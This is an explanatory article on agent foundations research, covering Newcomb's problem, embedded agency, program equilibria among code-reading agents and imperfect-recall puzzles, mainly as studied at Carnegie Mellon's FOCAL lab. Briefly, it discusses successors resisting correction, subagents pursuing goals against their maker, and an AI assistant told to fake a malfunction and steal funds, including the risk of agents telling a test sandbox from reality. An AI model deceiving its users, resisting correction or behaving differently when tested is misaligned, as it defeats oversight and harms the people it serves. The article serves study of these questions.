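# Computer science departments and the questions of agent foundations

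## The questions, the groups and the ideas they share

Agent foundations is the part of AI safety research that studies what it means for an agent to choose rationally when it is part of the world it is reasoning about. An agent here is anything that picks actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a firm or a program. Textbook theories of choice treat the agent as separate from its problem and able to work out what each action would lead to and take the best one. Software is rarely in that position, because its owner can copy it, a rival can predict what it will do by reading its code or simulating it, and the world around it contains far more than its memory can hold.

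Work on agent foundations began largely outside universities, among people worried about the long-run risks of AI. Much of the early writing came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The field is still small. Iliad's *Announcing Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* describes a five-day meeting planned for about 35 people in March 2026 at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon now work on some of the same questions. Computer scientists elsewhere do too, in some cases because safety researchers raised the questions and in others for their own reasons.

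### A program against its copy

Most of the difficulty shows up in one small case. Two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, game theory's stock example of a clash between individual and joint interest. Each must cooperate or defect, once, with no contact and no way to make a binding deal. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs, where the first number in each cell goes to the program that picks the row:

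| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other program cooperates, defecting earns 4 points and cooperating earns 3. If the other program defects, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. Defecting earns one point more either way (game theorists say that it strictly dominates). The other program faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

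Mutual defection is also the only Nash equilibrium of this game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided the players may randomise. His theorem does not guarantee that the equilibrium is good for the players. Caspar Oesterheld, who co-wrote the paper above, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in an interview that an agent can be extremely good at responding to its surroundings and still end up in an equilibrium that is bad for everyone.

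If the second program is an exact copy of the first and has the same input, it gives the same output (leaving random number generators aside). This rules out two cells of the table. Either both programs cooperate and get 3 points each, or both defect and get 1, which looks like a good reason to cooperate. But the earlier argument for defecting didn't assume that the players were different, so it still applies, and the program earns one point more by defecting whatever the copy does.

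People almost never have to deal with a copy of themselves. Conitzer and Oesterheld note that copying is normal for software, and two people may well send copies or near-copies of the same agent to deal with each other on their behalf.

### Newcomb's problem and two theories of choice

Philosophers have argued about this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he credited to the physicist William Newcomb. You can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one holding $1,000. A predictor has already examined you. If it predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1 million inside. Otherwise, it left the box empty. You know all this and that the predictor is usually right, and nothing you do now can change what is in the box.

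Two theories of rational choice give opposite advice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on your choosing it. Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. If *s* ranges over the states that your act cannot influence, such as the contents of the box, and *u* is the utility of an act in a state, the two quantities are:

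- EDT: V(act) = Σ P(*s* | act) · u(act, *s*)
- CDT: U(act) = Σ P(*s*) · u(act, *s*)

They differ only in the probability. EDT lets the act count as evidence about the state, and CDT does not.

In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) calculates the expected payoffs when the predictor is right 90% of the time. Under EDT, taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. One box is the better choice under EDT for any accuracy above 50.05%. Under CDT, if *q* is your probability that the million is already there, one box is worth $1,000,000*q* and both are worth $1,000 more, so taking both is better regardless of the predictor's accuracy.

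The same calculation applies to the two programs. Suppose the opponent is a near-copy that makes the same move with probability *r*. The program's expected payoff is 3*r* conditional on cooperating and 4(1 − *r*) + *r*, or 4 − 3*r*, conditional on defecting. EDT therefore favours cooperation when *r* exceeds two thirds; at 90%, the expected payoffs are 2.7 and 1.3. CDT uses a fixed probability *p* that the other program cooperates and compares 3*p* with 3*p* + 1, so it favours defection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and separately David Lewis, saw in the late 1970s that a dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them. "Newcomb-like" has since come to describe any decision problem in which the outcome depends on a prediction or a copy of the agent's own choice.

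CDT's lower payoff in Newcomb's problem is not enough reason to reject it. Suppose that one gene causes both a disease and a fondness for some harmless habit. Indulging the habit is then evidence that you have the gene, but it does not make you ill, and giving it up would not cure you. Most people find the causal reasoning obviously right in such cases, and CDT's defenders say that Newcomb's problem has the same structure. Critics usually reply that people who take one box end up richer. The defenders answer that the predictor has set up a situation that rewards irrationality. Some also concede that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before facing the choice, even though taking one box remains irrational when the moment comes.

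That concession has little practical importance for a person, but it is central to a programmer's work, because writing an agent means choosing its dispositions. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), an early statement from the safety community, takes the programmer's position. It argues that someone writing the decision algorithm of an agent that will play a perfect copy of itself should not make it follow CDT, and that cooperation still seems prudent if the match is only 90%. This is the external perspective, in which a designer chooses which agent to build. The argument is much less decisive from the internal perspective of the agent making the decision, because the agent can always reason that it has no control over the other program's move.

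Neal notes that 57 years of debate have not produced a consensus. He thinks taking two boxes is right whenever the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, such as what people with your education and history tend to do. But he also thinks that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate your thoughts. If the simulation has experiences like yours, you cannot tell whether you are the actual person or the simulation whose choice determines what goes into the box, and then even CDT recommends taking one box. Neal calls such a simulation fantastic, and for human beings it is. People routinely run copies of programs to see what they do, though whether a program would face the same uncertainty about being the copy depends on what one thinks a program can be uncertain about.

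Some researchers reject both causal and evidential decision theory. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) treats Newcomb's problem as a problem for learning agents and argues that causal and evidential reasoners both get its causal structure wrong.

### The four problems of "Embedded Agency"

Copies and predictors are only some of the field's concerns. *Embedded Agency*, a survey by two MIRI researchers, Demski and Garrabrant (2019), covers a wider list. It compares two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that environment and made of the same stuff, and her choice is one of the facts about it.

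There is a good theory of agents like Alexei. AIXI, a mathematical model due to Marcus Hutter, assigns a probability to every computable environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. But AIXI is uncomputable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it. Agents like Emmy still lack such a theory, and Demski and Garrabrant divide what is missing into four areas, which they warn are closely connected.

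**Decision theory.** To choose the best action, an agent has to work out what would happen if it took actions it will not take. This can go wrong even in a simple case. Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants only money. It knows its own source code and searches for proofs about what each choice would yield. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Now consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If this sentence were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, since in logic a conditional with a false "if" part is true. So the agent can prove that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself.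 Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

The second difficulty arises when observers can work out how an agent behaves, as a card game illustrates. Alice draws a card, High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability *p* that it is High. Alice loses *p*² dollars whatever the card is; Bob loses *p*² if it is Low and (1 − *p*)² if it is High. If Bob's real belief is *q*, his expected loss is (1 − *q*)*p*² + *q*(1 − *p*)², which is smallest at *p* = *q*, so he does best by stating his real belief. A payment rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

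If Alice holds a Low card, she can reduce her loss to zero by showing it. But if she always shows Low cards, her silence reveals that she has a High one. Bob, who understands her well, then says the probability of High is 1, and she loses a dollar. Averaged over the two cards, she loses 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says the probability is one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to never showing her card, but if she drew a Low card, she would want to break that commitment. Under updateless decision theory, a proposal from the safety community, she should do what her earlier self would have committed her to. But her earlier self must have foreseen every situation she could end up in, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

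**Embedded world-models.** Bayesian learning starts from a set of hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that fit the evidence. Many of its guarantees assume that the truth is in the set, which is called realizability. Without realizability, a learner that gives hypothesis *h* the initial probability π(*h*) still never falls more than −log π(*h*) behind *h* in total predictive score, but its probabilities may be badly calibrated and its beliefs may swing back and forth forever. Self-reference makes things worse, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate by imagining someone mapping a road while the builders read the map and deliberately prove it wrong. This area also includes logical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts that already follow from what one knows, such as the output of a long calculation.

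**Robust delegation.** An agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or improves itself, has to hand its goals to something it cannot fully check. How can the agent trust reasoning more powerful than its own? How can the successor learn goals that its maker holds inconsistently? How can a successor be made corrigible, meaning that it allows correction even when its own goals give it a motive to resist?

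**Subsystem alignment** is the problem that an agent's parts can end up working against it. For example, someone who wants to save the world might set up a process whose only goal is to make money, and that process may come to favour plans that make money but wreck the world. A more troublesome version happens by accident, when a search through a rich enough space of possible solutions finds one that is itself pursuing a goal.

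### Who took the questions up

At Carnegie Mellon, Vincent Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), and Oesterheld is its assistant director. A grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation helped set up the lab. In the Future of Life Institute's *Vincent Conitzer*, Conitzer describes its aim as a game theory suited to advanced autonomous agents, with a focus on cooperation. The lab holds that new game theory is needed for agents that can be copies of one another or read one another's code before they act.

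Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass at Cornell came from theoretical computer science and made fewer changes to game theory. In their machine games, players choose Turing machines, and a player's utility depends partly on the computing resources the chosen machine uses. On this view, ordinary game theory is adequate once utilities take computation into account.

Theorists of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial, error and reward, have arrived at Emmy's predicament in their own way. They commonly judge a learner by its regret, meaning how much less reward it earned than the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have. Some now assume that the world is too big for any agent to represent. These theorists want a theory of learners that are smaller than their world and never finish learning.

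Researchers on scoring rules and decision markets study payments like Bob's. A decision market forecasts the result of each available action so that someone can choose among them. Because the forecasts influence that choice, and therefore what happens, forecasters can profit from misreporting their beliefs. The researchers try to find a payment rule that removes this incentive when a predictor can influence events.

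Another doubt is whether any of this work applies to the systems that companies actually train. FAST's *Foundations of Agentic Systems Theory*, the prospectus for a workshop on AI agents, argues that the language model inside such an agent lacks both the rational behaviour of game theory's idealised players and the habits that culture and evolution gave people. Oesterheld tentatively leans the other way, suggesting to Filan that the rational-agent model may fit the AI systems people worry about better than it has ever fitted humans.

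## Carnegie Mellon: software agents need their own game theory

Giving AI systems nearly the right goals may not prevent conflict between them. Conitzer and Oesterheld begin their research agenda with a game in which two agents want almost exactly what people want and still produce the worst possible result.

### Two nearly aligned agents

The game is a version of the Traveler's Dilemma, which the economist Kaushik Basu published in 1994. Two agents provide a service together. Each chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its own part, and the whole service is only as good as the worse part. People care about nothing except the quality of the whole. The agents care about it too, but the one that chooses the lower quality also gets a bonus of 4 points. If they choose the same quality, they split the bonus. These are the payoffs for four of the eight levels, with the row agent's payoff first:

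| | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 9, 9 | 6, 10 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| 6 | 10, 6 | 8, 8 | 5, 9 | 0, 4 |
| 5 | 9, 5 | 9, 5 | 7, 7 | 0, 4 |
| 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both agents choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. An agent that drops to 6 gets 6 + 4 = 10, because it gives up one point of quality for two more points of bonus. The other agent's best reply is then 5, and the undercutting continues until both agents choose 0 and get 2 points each. This is the only equilibrium. An agent that raised its quality alone from there would leave the service at 0 and lose its half of the bonus to the other agent.

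Neither agent's payoff is more than 4 points away from the quality of the service. On a scale from 0 to 1,000 with the same bonus, that gap would be tiny compared with what is at stake, and both agents would still end up at 0. Undercutting stops benefiting the agent who does it only if the bonus is less than twice the smallest cut in quality.

Conitzer and Oesterheld conclude that aligning each agent separately does not guarantee that the agents will produce a good result together. They add that typical learning algorithms, which use only the learner's own payoff, would converge on the bad equilibrium. The same payoffs describe two agents that are each perfectly loyal to a different group of people, when the groups' interests differ slightly. That situation is probably common, although one example can't show how common the problem is.

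### Repetition and disarmament

Game theorists usually explain cooperation by repetition. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 4. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability γ, and both players use grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Cooperating throughout earns an expected total of 3/(1 − γ), while defecting from the start earns 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if γ is at least one third.

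Results known as folk theorems generalise this. If the players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for almost every combination of payoffs that the game can produce. The main condition is that each player must get more than the others could limit them to by acting together.

Some games happen only once, though, and Conitzer and Oesterheld give nuclear war as an example. Cooperation through repetition can also collapse suddenly. In a 2015 model by Moon and Conitzer, players on a social network pass on news of defections, and a gradual change in conditions can flip the network from full cooperation to none.

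Players who can prepare for a one-off game might instead disarm by taking turns giving up options, each checking that the other has done so before going further. Working out whether this can lead to a good outcome is computationally hard in general, but a good outcome is always reachable if the players can give up randomised strategies. Software developers could do this by taking turns to commit lines of code that rule those strategies out.

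### Programs that read each other

Repetition and disarmament would also make sense for people. Reading each other's decision procedure before acting is much more natural for software.

Suppose two charitable funds each have $10,000 left to give away. Both value a dollar spent on fighting global warming at 2 units. Each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3 units and gets nothing from clean streets in the other town. If both give to climate charities, each gets 40,000 units. If both clean their own streets, each gets 30,000. If one cleans its streets while the other gives to the climate, the first gets 50,000 and the second gets 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both funds clean streets.

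Now suppose that each fund lets an AI system decide and publishes the system's code, perhaps because donors demand it. Conitzer and Oesterheld model this as a program game. Each fund submits a program, which receives the other program's source code as input and returns an action. The funds get the payoffs of the original game for those actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, in which the strategies are programs. Conitzer and Oesterheld analyze the game from the external perspective of the people who choose the programs, so ordinary game theory applies to that choice.

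The idea is older than the AI safety community. Oesterheld told Filan that it first appeared in 1984 and that researchers have reinvented it about three times. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in a 2004 paper.

The early papers all found the same cooperative program. It compares the two source codes, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player wants to switch.

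Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem with programs of this kind. They can support any payoffs that the players could reach with independent strategies, as long as each player gets at least what the others could hold them down to. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. For example, one player might always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time, earning them 1.8 and 3.4 points. The first player accepts this because the second player's program defects against anything except the agreed program, which would leave the first player with at most 1 point. With so many equilibria available, two players who each aim for one that slightly favours themselves may fail to reach any of them.

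The bigger practical problem is that both players must submit exactly the same text. As Oesterheld pointed out to Filan, one extra space in one program makes both defect. Writing the rule in one program the other way round, as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate", has the same effect. The two funds would probably need different code anyway, because they support different causes.

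### Simulating the opponent

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) had proposed programs that look for mathematical proofs about each other's behaviour, but it may be impossible to prove much about a large neural network. Running a network is easier, and Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2018) proposed programs that run each other instead.

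With a small probability ε, Oesterheld's program, εGroundedFairBot, cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against εGroundedFairBot and copies the opponent's action. Without the random chance of cooperating immediately, two such programs would keep simulating each other and never finish.

When two of these programs meet, the first will probably simulate the second, which will probably simulate the first, and so on. Each run has probability ε of ending the chain, so there are 1/ε runs on average, including the real one, or 100 if ε is 1%. The last run cooperates, the run that started it copies it, and so on back to the real program. The two programs always cooperate and get 3 points each.

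Against a program that always defects, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with probability ε and defects otherwise, so the defector earns 4ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 3ε. If ε is below 2/3, this is less than the 3 it would earn by always cooperating. Defecting only some of the time also earns less than 3, because a program that cooperates with probability *p* earns 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*p*, which rises with *p*. Two εGroundedFairBots are therefore in equilibrium when ε is below 2/3.

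This threshold matches the one for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Oesterheld compares εGroundedFairBot to tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round of a repeated game and then copies the opponent's last move. The chain of simulations works like a repeated game that continues with probability 1 − ε. Cooperation in the repeated game needed a continuation probability of at least one third, so here ε can be at most two thirds.

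A designer has to choose ε. At ε = 1/2, two copies need two runs on average, and a constant defector still earns just 2.5. But εGroundedFairBot earns 1 − ε against a constant defector, so it would lose half a point compared with defecting. At ε = 1%, it loses only a hundredth of a point but needs 100 runs on average to cooperate with its copy. Filan thought so many runs were wasteful. Oesterheld agreed but suggested that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random instead of running every step.

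εGroundedFairBot can also cooperate with programs built on a different principle. Oesterheld covers this in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022). One proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies the opponent's. Against εGroundedFairBot the proof is easy, since εGroundedFairBot either cooperates outright or copies. The proof-based program therefore cooperates, and εGroundedFairBot copies it.

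εGroundedFairBot has a weakness: it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could earn 4 by defecting. Filan found this sad. Oesterheld replied that whether defecting is better depends on who wrote the opponent. A sophisticated player might randomise between an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the unconditional cooperator. A program that defected against the first would then lose the cooperation of the second. He added that in a real tournament, an unconditional cooperator is more likely to come from someone who misunderstood the game, so it makes sense to exploit it.

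### Three or more players

With two opponents, a program has to start two simulations, each of which may start two more. If ε is below one half, new simulations start faster, on average, than the coin tosses end them. At ε = 1%, the process has only about a 1% chance of ever stopping. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this problem by coordinating when the simulations stop.

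In their design, every program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 as part of its input. The program finds the first number below ε and counts the numbers before it. If there are none, it plays an opening move. If there are *T*, it simulates all the players, itself included, on *T* shortened lists, with the first number removed, then the first two, and so on up to *T*. All the simulated programs stop at the same number, so the process ends. Their actions form the record of an imaginary repeated game with *T* rounds, and the program chooses its action in response. Because it has the whole record, it can use strategies with a long memory, such as grim trigger, that εGroundedFairBot cannot use.

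If ε is small, these programs take infinitely long on average when run naively, because they repeat the same simulations. If they store the results, the average running time is finite and grows only polynomially with 1/ε.

Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that holds for any number of players when they all receive the same list. Every combination of payoffs that the players could reach by coordinating their actions can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player does strictly better than the worst payoff the others could force on them. The theorem fails when the players have only private lists, as a story about pirates shows.

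Three pirates have 30 pieces of gold. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all three cooperate, each gets 10 pieces. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but two pirates can punish the third for defecting if they both hire lawyers, because two lawyers together enforce a split that gives everyone 9, whatever the third pirate does.

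With a shared list, both honest pirates simulate the same history and hire lawyers at the same time, but with private lists they simulate different histories, and the first pirate can exploit this by defecting with probability 3/4. The first pirate's program decides whether to defect using a number just past the stopping point. That number stays the same in every simulation a given opponent runs, so each opponent sees either constant defection or none, and simulating more rounds doesn't help.

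Each opponent catches the first pirate with probability 3/4, independently of the other opponent and of what the first pirate really does. Both opponents hire lawyers with probability 9/16, in which case the first pirate gets 9. Otherwise the first pirate gets 14 if really defecting and 10 if not. The first pirate averages 10.75, more than the 10 from honest cooperation. If the opponents punish by defecting instead of hiring lawyers, the first pirate still averages about 10.66.

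Cooper and colleagues also prove that even programs allowed to simulate one another in more elaborate ways can't sustain full cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. Researchers don't yet know exactly which equilibria such programs can reach.

The folk theorem does hold without shared randomness when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma above is one such game, since cooperating takes 1 point from you and gives the other player 3. In these games the punishments add up, so the punishers don't have to act at the same moment.

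### What "robust" means

When Cooper and colleagues presented this work at a conference, a game theorist at their poster found it strange that they had no formal definition of robustness. Game theory has stricter versions of Nash equilibrium for similar purposes, such as trembling-hand perfection, which requires an equilibrium to survive small mistakes by the players. "Robust program equilibrium" is not a solution concept in this sense. The exact-copy program and εGroundedFairBot both form Nash equilibria with their own copies, so the standard definition gives no reason to prefer either.

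Oesterheld conceded this to Filan, saying that robustness here is an intuitive notion that many people find compelling. He said the closest thing to a formal version is the condition that a program should respond to its opponent's behaviour and ignore how the opponent's code is written. Programs that work by simulation meet this condition, because replacing the opponent with a differently written program that gives the same output on every input doesn't change the simulating program's behaviour.

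This solves the problem of the extra space, but it leaves open how to treat an opponent whose behaviour is slightly different. Suppose the opponent cooperates 95% of the time. With ε at 1%, εGroundedFairBot also cooperates about 95% of the time, and both players get about 2.9 points. The exact-copy program would defect every time, getting 3.85 points and leaving the opponent with 0.05. In this case it is easy to see which program handles the difference better. But Oesterheld doesn't know how harshly a player should punish someone who defects 5% more often, and he suspects the answer depends on the game.

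The game theorist's objection therefore stands. Without a definition of robustness, nobody can prove that one program is more robust than another or search for the most robust one. Designers can still test a program against particular changes, as in the example above, and εGroundedFairBot does well against the changes that break the exact-copy program.

The version for three or more players gives up some of this advantage. Its folk theorem requires everyone to use the same list of random numbers and the same ε, and to punish anyone who uses private randomness instead. Filan worried that this was a lot to coordinate on, and Oesterheld accepted it as a drawback of the method. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, the programs still stop, but they no longer correspond to a repeated game, as the theorem requires.

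### Paying to simulate

Program games also require both sides to reveal their code, which they often won't want to do. Oesterheld noted that trading firms keep their algorithms secret because one firm's gain is usually another's loss. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies a more limited kind of openness, in which only one player can simulate the other, with a deduction from its payoff for doing so.

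In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings, and a company called Bobble offers her an AI assistant to manage the money. If the assistant is honest, it makes a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split. But Bobble may have told the assistant to fake a malfunction and take all $150,000. In every equilibrium, Bobble is so likely to cheat that Alice turns down the offer, and neither gains anything.

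Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code. For $7,000, Alice can now hire a programmer to run the assistant in a sandbox and find out what it will do. If she always did this, Bobble would never cheat, but then she could save the $7,000 by trusting Bobble blindly. So both sides have to randomise. Let *d* be the probability that Bobble cheats. In thousands of dollars, Alice expects:

- from blind trust: 25(1 − *d*) − 100*d*
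- from simulating, and trusting only if the assistant passes: 25(1 − *d*) − 7

The two are equal when *d* is 7%. Bobble earns $25,000 by being honest, and $150,000 by cheating if Alice trusts it blindly. It is indifferent between honesty and cheating when she trusts it blindly one time in six. In this equilibrium, Alice simulates five times out of six and Bobble cheats 7% of the time. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

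How often Alice simulates depends only on Bobble's payoffs, so making simulation cheaper doesn't lead her to simulate more often. If the cost fell to $1,000, she would still simulate five times out of six, but Bobble would cheat only 1% of the time. She would do better to walk away if the cost rose above $20,000. The old equilibrium also survives, because Alice won't pay for a simulation if she thinks Bobble is very likely to cheat.

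Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation helps in all games where the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the player who can be simulated (leaving aside games with certain ties in the payoffs). If simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount, these games have an equilibrium that both players strictly prefer to every equilibrium of the game without simulation.

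In other games, simulation can do harm. In a zero-sum game it can only hurt the player whose moves it reveals. More surprisingly, it can hurt the player who does the simulating, as in this game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Left is always better for the column player, and the row player's best reply to it is Down, which gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. If the row player can simulate the column player without losing any payoff, there is a second equilibrium, in which the column player chooses Right, expecting the row player to see this and answer with Up. The column player then gets 2 and the row player only 1.

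Simulation can even hurt both players. In one example, two partners could build a business worth 100 points to each of them. The second partner would keep their share in an account with a four-letter password. The first partner could try to guess the password and steal the money, but there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess means jail. Without simulation, the partners go into business and the first doesn't try to steal. If the first partner can easily simulate the second, they can find out which password the second would choose. The second partner expects this and refuses to go into business.

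It is therefore worth checking whether simulation will help before making it possible. This is computationally hard in general, but when the payoffs contain no coincidental ties and simulating reduces the simulator's payoff only slightly, the time needed to find all the equilibria grows linearly with the size of the payoff table.

These results also assume that a simulation reveals exactly what the other player will do, including the outcome of any random choice. Another trust game, from Cooper and colleagues, shows what can happen without that assumption. The first player can send $3 to the second, and the money doubles on the way. The second player can either keep all $6 or return $4 and keep $2. Suppose the first player simulates the second once and sends the money only if the simulated player returns some. If the simulation reveals only one random sample of the second player's behaviour,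 a second player who keeps everything a quarter of the time receives the money three times out of four and makes $3 on average when it arrives. That averages $2.25 per game, compared with $2 for always returning $4. If the first player runs two simulations and sends the money only if the simulated player returns some in both, the same strategy averages only $1.69.

Kovařík and colleagues list several other conditions for simulation to work in practice. Alice must examine the same code that Bobble runs, and Bobble must be willing to reveal it even if it contains trade secrets. The assistant must also be unable to tell the sandbox from the real account, which Kovařík and colleagues expect to become harder to ensure as AI agents become more capable.

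## Agents that forget or cannot tell which copy they are

An agent being tested in a sandbox, like the Bobble assistant in the previous section, cannot know whether it is in the sandbox or managing real money. Philosophers have argued for decades, without agreeing, about questions like what probability it should assign to being in the sandbox. Researchers at FOCAL turned the question into one about maximising polynomials, which made it possible to identify the parts a computer can solve.

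### The car that forgets

Conitzer and Oesterheld describe a car with a human driver and an AI that wakes up and takes over when something goes badly wrong, such as the driver falling asleep. The car keeps no record of these events, perhaps to spare the driver embarrassment or a higher insurance premium, so the AI never remembers waking before. Half of all drivers are good and will have one serious problem while they own the car, and the other half are bad and will have two. When the AI wakes up, how likely is it that the driver is good?

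Some people say the probability that the driver is good is 1/2, because the AI was going to wake at least once whoever the driver was, so waking gives it no new information. Others say 1/3. Among 100 cars, the 50 good drivers cause 50 wakings and the 50 bad drivers cause 100. The AI can't tell which of these 150 wakings it is in, and only 50 involve a good driver. Philosophers call the two groups halfers and thirders. The groups usually argue about Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle Adam Elga discussed in 2000, in which a coin toss decides whether a sleeper wakes once or twice. An agent faces the same puzzle if there is a 50% chance that its opponent simulated it once before the real game.

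Checking which number leads to worse decisions might settle this. Suppose the AI can hand control back to the driver each time it wakes. Each handover gains 3 points if the driver is good and loses 2 if the driver is bad. A bad driver gets control twice, so handing back every time earns ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −0.5 on average, and the AI should refuse.

A thirder who uses causal decision theory (CDT) calculates ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅓ and refuses. A halfer who uses CDT calculates ½ × 3 − ½ × 2 = 0.5 and makes the mistake of handing back. But a halfer who uses evidential decision theory (EDT) treats handing back now as evidence of also handing back at the other waking. This raises the loss with a bad driver to 4 points, so the halfer calculates ½ × 3 − ½ × 4 = −0.5 and refuses.

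Thirders who use EDT make the opposite mistake. If the loss is only 1 point, handing back every time earns 0.5 points on average. But they calculate ⅓ × 3 − ⅔ × 2 = −⅓ and refuse, because they count the second waking twice, once in their belief and again in the consequences.

Whether 1/2 or 1/3 is a good belief for making decisions therefore depends on the decision theory it is paired with. Conitzer and Oesterheld's rule of thumb is that thirders decide well with CDT and halfers with EDT.

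### The absent-minded driver

In 1997, the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published a harder case. A driver's home is off the second exit of a highway. Getting home is worth 4 points, taking the first exit is worth 0, and missing both exits is worth 1. The exits look identical, and the driver can't remember whether they have already passed one. Game theorists call this absentmindedness. It is an extreme form of imperfect recall, which means that a player may forget earlier moves or observations.

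A driver who always exits gets 0, and one who always continues gets 1. No fixed rule leads home, because that takes a different choice at each exit. If the driver continues with probability *p* at every exit, the expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is greatest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Randomising is strictly better here, which never happens for a lone decision maker with perfect recall.

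Under the plan, the driver always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so a thirder who reaches an exit assigns probability 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5 to it being the first. If the driver now reconsiders *p* for this exit and any later one, the expected payoff is 3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*), which is greatest at *p* = 1/3. The driver would abandon the best plan without having learned anything unexpected or changed what they want. Battigalli (1997) describes this as Piccione and Rubinstein's point that an optimal plan need not be consistent over time.

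With CDT, a thirder can stick to the plan. The driver assumes that only the present choice is open and that the plan governs the other exit. Continuing from the first exit is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p*, and continuing from the second is worth 1. Weighted by the chance of being at each exit, the options are worth:

- continue: (4 − 3*p* + *p*)/(1 + *p*) = (4 − 2*p*)/(1 + *p*)
- exit: 4*p*/(1 + *p*)

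At *p* = 2/3, exiting and continuing are both worth 1.6, so the driver has no reason to change the plan. Continuing is better at any lower *p* and exiting is better at any higher *p*, so no other plan is stable.

A halfer who uses EDT reaches the same answer more directly. The driver was certain to reach an exit, so reaching one is no evidence about how the trip will go. Choosing *p* now means choosing it at both exits, so the expected payoff is again 4*p* − 3*p*², which is highest when *p* is 2/3.

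The other two pairings do not arrive at the best *p*. If a thirder using EDT lets their belief about which exit they are at vary with *p*, the expected payoff is (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest when *p* is about 0.53. A halfer using CDT, who splits belief evenly between the exits of any trip that reaches both, settles at about 0.74.

These figures depend on the exact statement of each theory. *Lost memories and useless coins* finds that all four pairings lead to different solutions, and draws lessons about how to formulate CDT and interpret randomised plans. *Rational updating at the crossroads* (2024) defends the 0.53 answer and argues that it alone protects the driver from a Dutch book, a series of bets that each look acceptable when offered but together guarantee a loss. Conitzer published a Dutch book against Sleeping Beauties who follow EDT in 2015, and he and Oesterheld cite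 it when they warn that the choice of variant matters.

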